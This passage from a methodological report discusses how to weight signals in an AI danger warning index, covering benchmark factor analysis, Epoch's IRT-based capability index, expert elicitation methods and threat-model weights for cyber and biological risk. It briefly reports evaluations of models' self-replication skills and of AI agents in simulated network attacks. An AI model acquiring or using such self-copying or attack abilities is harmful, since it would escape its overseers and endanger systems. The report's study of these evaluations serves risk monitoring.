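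A high loading may therefore mean little more than that a benchmark has risen steadily with the others. This is a problem for a warning index, because a dangerous ability that stayed near zero for years and has just begun to rise will have a low correlation with the benchmarks, and so a low weight, just when the builder most needs to notice it.

Whether the weights remain valid also depends on why the benchmarks rise together. According to Burnham, one underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. If the abilities are separate, the correlations could weaken whenever developers change their priorities. He takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and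 March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a change.

Two rankings can also agree closely across thousands of models but differ on which models are best. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It estimated a general factor and adjusted it for differences such as who had submitted the model. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Sha and Zhao found that random changes to the leaderboard's weights changed which model ranked first 38% of the time. A warning index usually follows the best models available, so these differences matter more to it than the overall correlation.

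### The ECI model

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, which doesn't exist for AI. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model scores near 100%, and nobody runs new benchmarks on every old model. IRT avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. If one model has taken both an old and a new benchmark, its two scores help show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale.

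The ECI describes each model by its capability, C, and each benchmark by its difficulty, D, and its slope, α. The expected score, p, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks on unusual data. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. So a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

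In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used least squares, which picks the values that minimise the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, and added a mild penalty on extreme values. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch publishes the average of each model's range and a 90% interval.

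The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Actual scores scatter around the expected score p with a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks towards 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to vary. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and uses no information about release dates or computing power.

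Scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at an alarm threshold of 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the two anchor values are fixed, they have no error range, and every other model's interval is for its position relative to them.

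Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, while accepting that it cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the original statistical model explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Its errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several of them doing worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

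### The weights the ECI implies

Nobody sets weights for the ECI, but each benchmark still has a definite influence on a model's result, which the formulas above make it possible to estimate. Suppose the difficulties and slopes are already known. A small rise of ΔC in capability raises the expected score by αp(1 − p)ΔC. Dividing an error in the score by αp(1 − p) therefore converts it into an error in capability. Since the score has a noise variance of 4σ²p(1 − p), the capability reading that it provides has a variance of

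4σ²p(1 − p) / [αp(1 − p)]² = 4σ² / [α²p(1 − p)]

The best way to combine several such readings, if their errors are independent, is to weight them by inverse variance. This gives

influence of a benchmark ∝ α²p(1 − p) / σ²

Doubling the slope quadruples the influence. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the expected score is 50% and falls towards zero as the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard. The next table applies the formula to Epoch's published values for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, assuming the two are equally noisy.

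| Model's ECI | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML | Influence of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 4% | 23% | 1.4 |
| 150 | 72% | 59% | 5.7 |
| 160 | 96% | 76% | 1.6 |
| 170 | 99% | 88% | 0.36 |

ARC-AGI counts nearly six times as much as WeirdML for a model scoring 150, but only about a third as much for a model scoring 170, even though the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are unchanged. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would gain those 20 points in about 17 months.

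The effect on an index can be large. If an index contained only these two benchmarks, and a model's ARC-AGI score implied a capability 10 points higher than its WeirdML score did, then at capability levels near 150 the index would be about 8.5 points above the WeirdML reading, compared with less than 3 points near 170. The same relative strength on ARC-AGI could therefore trigger a warning at one capability level but not at another.

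The formula is an approximation because it uses only the mean and variance of a score. Epoch assumes a beta distribution, under which small differences near 100% can still be informative. If σ is 0.1 for both benchmarks, a calculation using the full distribution gives ARC-AGI a relative influence of about 2.3 at 170. Epoch treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, however, which discards some of that information. ARC-AGI clearly loses influence as models approach its ceiling, but how much it loses depends on the noise, the assumed distribution and the cap on scores.

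Because the weights shift, the index moves away from saturated benchmarks without anyone having to decide when to retire them, which a fixed average can't do. But a builder who wants to justify an alarm can't point to one set of weights.

### Splitting a benchmark

The influences add up only if the errors on different benchmarks are independent once the model's capability is known. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately doubles its total influence if each half has the same slope and noise as the original, even though no model has answered any new questions.

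Doubling a benchmark's influence when it is split in half would be right if the halves provided independent evidence. If the noise came only from the choice of questions, splitting would not change the influence, because each half would have twice the variance. But much of the noise in the ECI arises because a model may be unusually good or bad at a whole subject, which affects both halves alike. Suppose a model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions. The choice of questions contributes a variance of 0.25/200, or 0.00125, and suppose the model's particular talent for the subject contributes 0.01. The total variance is 0.01125 for the whole benchmark and 0.0125 for each half, so entering the halves separately multiplies the benchmark's influence by 2 × 0.01125/0.0125, or 1.8.

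Principal components have the same weakness. In the earlier example, an index with one benchmark and the danger signal would give each a weight of 0.50. Adding a second benchmark that correlates with the first at 0.9 cuts the danger signal's weight to 0.17, even though the danger has not changed and the builder has only measured general capability again. With three benchmarks the weight is 0.10, and with ten it is 0.02.

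Real data contain many near-duplicates. FrontierMath appears twice in Burnham's first component, once for its three easier tiers and once for its hardest. Squaring the weights gives these two entries a combined effective weight of 9.9%, more than the 9.0% for GPQA Diamond, which has the highest single weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They estimate that the leaderboard's six scores carry about as much information as two independent scores. They also found that the 20 categories in a test of how well models call software functions form only seven distinct groups, partly because the test measures much the same skill in Python, Java and JavaScript.

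The assumption of independent errors also fails for individual questions. Hardy and colleagues tried six factor structures, and with each one, some pairs of questions remained correlated after they removed the factors. Ignoring these correlations distorts the weights and makes error ranges too narrow.

Besides averaging near-duplicates, a builder can give each group of related tests its own factor. Hardy and colleagues prefer a bifactor model, a version of this approach in which every question depends on general capability and on one factor specific to its benchmark. Extra questions on the same subject then mostly make the estimate of the specific factor more precise. The builder still has to decide which tests belong together, and benchmark labels are an imperfect guide because Hardy and colleagues found that some of the leftover correlations ran across benchmarks.

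### When a plain average is enough

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, assumes that all questions have the same slope. In that case the number of correct answers contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability. Truong and Koyejo prove this by writing out the probability of a particular pattern of answers. If θ is the model's ability, βⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and yⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability is

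e^(θS) × e^(−Σyⱼβⱼ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − βⱼ))

Here S is the total number of correct answers. The pattern of answers affects the estimate of θ only through S, because the middle term does not involve θ and the last term is the same for every pattern. Two models that took the same questions and got the same number right therefore receive the same ability estimate, even if the questions one got right were harder.

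If the slopes differ, the first term becomes e^(θΣαⱼyⱼ), and the builder needs a total that weights each correct answer by its question's slope. If a test has two questions with slopes of 2 and 0.5, and two models each answer a different one correctly, their weighted scores are 2 and 0.5, whereas an unweighted total would give both models a score of 1.

The same reasoning applies approximately to whole benchmarks. In the ECI, one percentage point on a benchmark counts in proportion to α/σ². With equal noise, a point on ARC-AGI is always worth about 2.6 points on WeirdML (0.21/0.08), so a plain average of the two scores would always undervalue ARC-AGI. The relative influence in the table still changes, because a model near the ceiling of ARC-AGI has very few points left to gain.

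Even when all the slopes are equal, an average score and an IRT estimate can trigger a growth alarm at different times. On a test with equally difficult questions, a rise from 50% to 55% raises estimated ability by 0.20 on the Rasch scale, while a rise from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75. If the average climbed by five points every quarter over this range, its growth would be steady, but growth in the ability estimate would accelerate.

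### More than one ability

One way to stop general capability from drowning out everything else is to estimate several abilities at once. In a multidimensional version of the ECI, a benchmark would have a separate slope for each ability, and α(C − D) would become

α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + … − d

where d sets the benchmark's overall difficulty. There is some evidence that the extra abilities are worth having. Zhu tested how well scores on other benchmarks predict a model's score on four tests of economically useful work. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain held for the linear methods that predicted best and disappeared with methods based on decision trees. It also appeared even though the standard rules had kept only one factor, so passing over a second factor for lack of shared variance can discard useful information.

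Estimating several abilities is much harder than estimating one. For example, a statistical model that uses mathematics and coding as its two abilities predicts exactly the same scores as one that uses their average and their difference, with the slopes adjusted to match. The data cannot determine which pair is right, so an alarm attached to "ability 2" has no fixed meaning. *SkillEval* (2026), which builds skill profiles of 3,811 AI models by another method, criticises multidimensional IRT for this reason and for being difficult to interpret. Sparse data add to the problem, because four or five scores are too few to place an AI model precisely on several scales.

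Builders can fix the meaning of each ability by specifying beforehand which tests depend on it. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 35 mathematical abilities by linking each question to the abilities it requires. This method needs answers to individual questions, whereas the ECI has only overall scores for each benchmark.

Epoch uses a simpler method, fitting separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, which does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well in other areas. A cyber index is more suitable for a warning than a general one because a model's strength in history or geometry does not count towards it. But Epoch scales all the domain indices to the level of the general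 one, so they cannot show whether cyber ability is growing faster than overall capability. An alarm based on growth in cyber-attack ability would need a scale with its own reference points.

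## Weights assigned by experts

Correlations can show that a count of failed safeguards moves separately from benchmark scores, but someone has to judge whether the count deserves more weight. Two common procedures, budget allocation and the analytic hierarchy process, turn experts' opinions about the signals into weights. Cooke's classical model instead weights the experts according to how well they answer test questions.

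### Budget allocation

Each expert divides 100 points among the signals, and the builder takes each signal's mean or median across the panel. The table applies three invented allocations to the signals from the first section's example, whose normalised values were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

| | Benchmark score | Dangerous-capability tests | Incidents | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.66 |
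| Expert 2 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Median, rescaled | 37.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.53 |

The median weights are 30, 40 and 10, which add up to only 80, so the builder has to rescale them to 100. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, only Expert 1's weights trigger the alarm. A builder who publishes only the panel's average hides that disagreement.

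Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, used budget allocation to set the weights in Stanford University's ranking of 36 countries by AI activity. Their experts, four senior members of their own team, separately weighted 42 indicators and the eight groups that contain them, and the tool uses the median weights. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave both a lower weight because the data covered too few countries. A warning index built this way could give too little weight to a danger because few people measure it.

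The weights hardly affect the top of Stanford's 2023 ranking, where the United States scored 70 and China 40. But only nine points separated third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can significantly alter the ranks of countries with similar scores.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs an AGI Readiness Index, which combines forecasts on eight questions. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes the workshop that produced the index's preliminary weights. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and proposed questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They debated the proposals, and then each participant distributed ten points among them. A question about laws on safety policies, outside audits and transparency tied for first place with one about a public list of AI safety incidents.

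The participants disagreed about what readiness meant, how much the questions overlapped, and which answers were already predictable. Hickman hoped readers would dispute the weights too. Figures on how much experts' weights differ are hard to find for any AI index, so it is unclear whether the spread in the invented table is wide or narrow.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Dividing points among a dozen signals at once is difficult. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts instead compare two signals at a time on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (an extreme difference). For example, an expert might rate signal A as 3 times as important as B and 5 times as important as C, and B as twice as important as C.

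| | A | B | C | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of A's row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the means, 3.80, gives the weights. Saaty's own method finds the weights as an eigenvector, as principal component analysis does, but with three signals it gives the same weights as the geometric means.

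The expert's answers don't quite agree with each other. If A is 3 times as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be 6 times as important as C, not 5. To measure the inconsistency, the builder multiplies each entry in A's row by the weight of that column's signal and adds the results:

1 × 0.648 + 3 × 0.230 + 5 × 0.122 = 1.947

This is 3.004 times A's own weight. With perfectly consistent answers the ratio, λ, would be exactly 3, the number of signals. The consistency index is

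(λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.0037 − 3) / 2 = 0.0018

Dividing the consistency index by 0.58, the average index for three-signal tables filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. A ratio below 0.1 is usually considered acceptable. If the expert had called A and C equally important, the ratio would have been 0.32, and the builder would have asked the expert to review the comparisons.

The check catches contradictions, but a consistent expert can still be wrong. If A is the benchmark score, B the dangerous-capability tests and C the incidents, these weights put the example index at 0.63, above the threshold. An equally consistent expert who ranked the tests above the benchmark by the same margins would put it at 0.47. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, and twelve signals need 66.

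### Importance and rates of exchange

With either procedure, index builders usually ask experts how important each signal is, but a weighted sum uses the answers to set how much a change in one signal offsets a change in another. An expert who calls one signal three times as important as another, without knowing their scales, has not said what that trade-off should be.

Stanford's tool uses min-max scaling across countries. In 2023 the United States led with 61 notable AI models and $67.2 billion of private investment. If the lowest-scoring countries had neither, and both indicators had the same overall weight, one notable model would count as much as $1.1 billion of investment. If American investment then doubled while the experts' weights and all other data stayed the same, one model would count as much as $2.2 billion.

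In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) chose the weights themselves for an index of 50 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They gave 0.35 to benchmark performance, 0.25 to adoption, 0.20 to user sentiment and 0.20 to the health of the surrounding software project. They call these weights a "principled prior" and say benchmarks get the largest because they measure most directly whether an agent does its job.

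That argument concerns importance, but the formulas also imply exchange rates between measures, which are harder to defend or even to notice. The formulas put adoption on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise in an agent's stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, adds about as much to the index as five percentage points on its average benchmark score. A tenfold rise in installations in the code editor VS Code adds about as much as two percentage points.

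The weights considerably changed the ranking of the 11 agents with published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The composite ranking had a correlation of only 0.25 with a ranking by benchmarks alone, and nine agents moved by at least two places. Cline rose from seventh to second, helped by its 3.7 million installations. Devin fell from third to ninth because it is a closed product with no public adoption figures, and the index counts missing figures as zero adoption.

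Gao and colleagues changed each weight by ten percentage points, and no agent moved more than one place in the ranking. But removing the adoption signal raised the index's correlation with SWE-bench scores from 0.03 to 0.57. Testing only small changes can therefore make an index look robust even when its results depend heavily on whether it includes a particular signal.

A builder can get rates of exchange by asking experts to score specific changes. In the first section's example, the share of dangerous-capability tests passed runs from 0% to 50%, and incidents run from 15 to 165 a month. Suppose an expert gives 100 points to the full rise in tests passed, 60 to the rise in incidents and 40 to the rise in the benchmark. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one percentage point on the tests is worth five incidents a month. If the builder lowers the danger level for incidents to 90,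 the rise in incidents is half as large, so the expert should halve its points to 30. The weights change to 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, but one percentage point on the tests is still worth five incidents a month.

The Metaculus index avoids part of this difficulty because all its signals are probabilities. If one question has twice the weight of another, a five-point change in its probability offsets a ten-point change in the other's.

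### Weighting the experts

The methods described so far give every expert equal weight. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, experts first answer test questions from their field whose true answers the builder knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that they believe have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions.

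Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. If N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fall in a bin and p is the share that should, the builder computes

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The builder chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the test questions.

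Small differences in performance can produce very large differences in weight. Suppose that, over ten questions, a careful expert's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers, and an overconfident expert's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. The careful expert has a T of 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83, while the overconfident expert has a T of 15.0 and a calibration score of 0.0018. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, the careful expert gets 99.6% of the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies and found that in 12 of them the weighted panel performed identically to its best expert.

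This method does not apply directly to an index, because the weight on a signal has no true value to score experts against. A builder could use the scores to weight an average of the experts' budget allocations, but that assumes that people who forecast benchmark results well are also good judges of harm. It seems better to ask the panel about something measurable, such as how much losses from cyber attacks would rise if models passed 50% of dangerous-capability tests instead of 20%, and to calculate the weights from the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) likewise recommends questions that describe a measurement someone could make in principle.

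### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of an early set of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, that comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions used to set the weights. A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and different ones to score the panel. Colson and Cooke review several such tests, including those by Clemen and by Eggstaff and colleagues, and add their own, which Cooke and colleagues later extended.

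| Test | Studies | Questions held back | Studies where performance weights did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen (2008) | 14 | One at a time | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | 62 | Every possible split | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 |

The tests share data, and the 49 studies include the 33. Clemen's result was not statistically significant, and in 2009 Lin and Cheng, who also held back one question at a time, found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke object that holding back one question at a time biases the test. Suppose two experts give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2, and a coin has landed on each side equally often, so they deserve equal weight. Holding back one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, and the panel then gives that tail a probability of only 0.32. The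 objection is sound, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

The 49 studies covered 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance-weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated on new questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but their narrower ranges more than offset this. The advantage was smaller for single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted panel. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights removed most of the difference, leaving the performance-weighted panel's error only about 12% lower.

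To test whether experts differ in skill, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. But experts may differ even if a few test questions measure the difference too poorly for weighting to help, just as estimation error can cancel the gain from weighting forecasts. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance-based ones. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%.

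Critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe argue that only experiments can settle the question. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a response to their earlier evaluation of the method, objects that the evaluation did not use the public record of expert performance. That record favours performance weights, but Cooke is an author of the two largest recent analyses, which still score panels mainly with his formula.

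Evidence from other forecasts is mixed. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study of COVID-19 predictions in the United States, performance weights made little difference to forecasts of cases. They made the human panel's forecasts of deaths better or worse depending on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to a panel of language models. The method gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it was not the best on every measure, and its advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

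Related test questions can also distort the weights. The calibration score treats the questions as independent, but one surprise can affect many answers. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An index builder who tested experts on next quarter's scores for ten AI benchmarks would probably have the same problem, because one unexpectedly strong model could push all ten scores above the experts' ranges.

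## Weights derived from threat models

A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm, what steps they would take and how much damage would follow. An index builder with a threat model for each danger can calculate weights from these models. Each signal's weight is proportional to how much a rise in that signal adds to expected harm, which is the harm of each threat multiplied by its probability, summed over all the threats.

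### From expected harm to weights

If threat j would do harm Hⱼ and has probability Pⱼ, expected harm is

E = H₁P₁ + H₂P₂ + … + HₘPₘ

A one-point rise in a signal makes some threats more likely and leaves others unchanged. Multiplying each increase in probability by the harm of that threat, and adding up the results, gives the signal's weight before rescaling:

wᵢ = Σⱼ Hⱼ × (increase in Pⱼ per point of signal i)

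Suppose an index contains a cyber test and a biology test, each relevant only to the matching threat. A major cyber attack would do 10 units of harm and a biological attack 100.

| Estimate for biology | Harm added per point, cyber test | Harm added per point, biology test | Cyber weight | Biology weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 per point | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
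| 0.004 per point | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 100 × 0.004 = 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.003 in a probability that nobody has measured swaps the weights. But unlike experts' ratings of importance, these weights are defined as exchange rates between signals, so they adjust automatically if the builder rescales a signal.

Some harm comes from many small attacks rather than one large one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the probability of an attack with the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. They estimate that public access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyber attacks. Phishing and other low-skill attacks account for 73% of this, so an index built on these figures would give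 most of its weight to signals of low-skill crime.

Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, as an illustration. They fitted the split among types of attack to a total of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, a figure uncertain by a factor of ten. If AI also helped defenders enough to prevent three quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $31 billion and the low-skill share to 40%. The weights would change a lot, but an alarm set at $1 billion would go off either way.

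The hardest input to find is the increase in probability per point. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated something close to it for nine kinds of cyber attack. They estimated how the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage would vary with AI scores on two cyber benchmarks. AI models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates, and nine human experts assessed one kind of attack. The study estimated that the AI of the time raised expected harm for seven of the nine kinds.

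The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the weights are least certain for the hardest tasks, which matter most in a warning index. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method in six steps, ending with a simulation that gives a range for overall risk. An index builder could likewise publish a range for each weight.

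Conditional forecasts are another possible source. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Dividing the difference between the fast and slow forecasts by the difference in capability would give roughly the number used in the formula. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that it is somewhat circular to ask AI models how dangerous AI is.

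### Attacks with several steps

Under the formula, every point on a signal adds the same amount of harm, which can't be true over a large range. At 0.02 per point, a rise of 50 points would take the probability of a cyber attack from 0 to 1, and further points couldn't increase it.

The assumption fails sooner when an attack needs several steps, because the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If three steps have chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the attack succeeds with probability 0.081. Raising the last chance by 0.1 doubles that probability, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 0.009. The next table shows what happens as the last step gets easier.

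| Chance at last step | Overall success | Gain from adding 0.1 to first step | Gain from adding 0.1 to last step | Last step's share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 33% |

The value of progress on the last step does not change. That step's share of the weight falls because progress on the other two steps becomes nine times as valuable once the last step no longer holds attackers back.

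Fixed weights also underestimate the effect of progress on several steps at once. If each of the three steps starts with a 0.2 chance of success, the overall chance is 0.008, and each step deserves the same weight. When all three chances reach 0.8, a sum with those initial weights gives an overall chance of 0.08, but the true chance is 0.51. An alarm based on the sum could therefore come far too late. Simultaneous progress is probably the usual case, since Jackson and colleagues expect the abilities needed at different steps to be highly correlated. For instance, a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at avoiding detection too.

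A builder can avoid both errors by multiplying the scores for the steps within each threat and then adding the products across threats. A zero at one step then makes that threat's product zero, which is correct for a single attack that can't proceed without that step but would be a serious flaw in a general index.

When an attacker can complete a step by any of several routes, the easiest route matters most. For example, if two independent routes into a network have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Raising the higher probability by 0.1 adds 0.09 to this total, while raising the lower one by 0.1 adds 0.02. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as a single route understates the risk.

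AI models are better at some steps of a task than others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results for RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, five leading models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep access to them. Averaging scores across the stages would have made self-replication look closer than it was.

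The scarce step can be hard to identify. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI gave attackers the most help with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Anterola and colleagues report that AI agents in a simulated attack on a company network got stuck on spreading from one computer to others and on copying data out. An index builder would weight different signals depending on which source they relied on.

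In biology, the steps where capability is still scarce are also the hardest to test. According to Anterola and colleagues, AI models already do very well on tests of planning and background knowledge, while physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still limit the later stages. They would count only gains at those later stages, but found no independently validated test that covers the whole process and leaves room for higher scores. They therefore decline to propose a biological threshold for use now. An index built from the available tests would give most of its weight to steps where capability is no longer scarce. This pattern may not last, because laboratory automation is reducing the physical obstacles.

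Giving little weight to the easier steps can delay a warning. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 on average in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, but neither finished the attack. In April, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished in two of ten attempts. An index that counted only completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April, although the average number of steps completed had been rising for months.

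A builder who wants earlier warning can calculate the weights for expected harm a year ahead. In the three-step example, suppose the last step is equally likely to stay at 0.1 or reach 0.9. A rise of 0.1 in the first step then adds 0.045 on average, five times what it adds now.

### The cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies the ECI method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On the resulting Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A lead in months does not change if the builder stretches or shifts the scale, so it remains meaningful even when the scale has no reference points.

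Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. According to Epoch, this was because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models were near the ceiling on many of the benchmarks then available. The gap became clear after harder tests appeared, so the date of an alarm based on the Cyber-ECI would have depended partly on when researchers published new benchmarks.

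The index mostly measures exploit development, which is turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in this skill, but is less sure about its ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for such searches, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

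The threat model affects the Cyber-ECI only through the choice of benchmarks, and their weights still depend on how steep and how noisy each benchmark is. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so exploitation was probably the step that limited attackers. The mix of benchmarks suited this situation partly by luck, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for higher scores. Epoch expects that wide access to models with strong cyber capabilities would force defenders to patch software much faster. The speed of patching might then decide how much damage attackers do, and none of the benchmarks measures it.

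### Capability and safeguards

Dangerous abilities do less harm if attackers can't use them. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for models that anyone can download. In their central case, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. One point of capability adds ten times as much expected harm at an exposure of 1 as at 0.1, so a fixed weight on capability can't be right for both.

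Concordia AI's Risk Indices combine capability and safeguard scores separately for each danger. Over the year covered by *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the record high index rose by 31% for cyber attacks and 38% for biology. The top scores on three cyber benchmarks rose by 28%, 60% and 66%. Better safeguards may have held the cyber index down, but the announcement gives no formula for combining the scores, so their effect is unclear.

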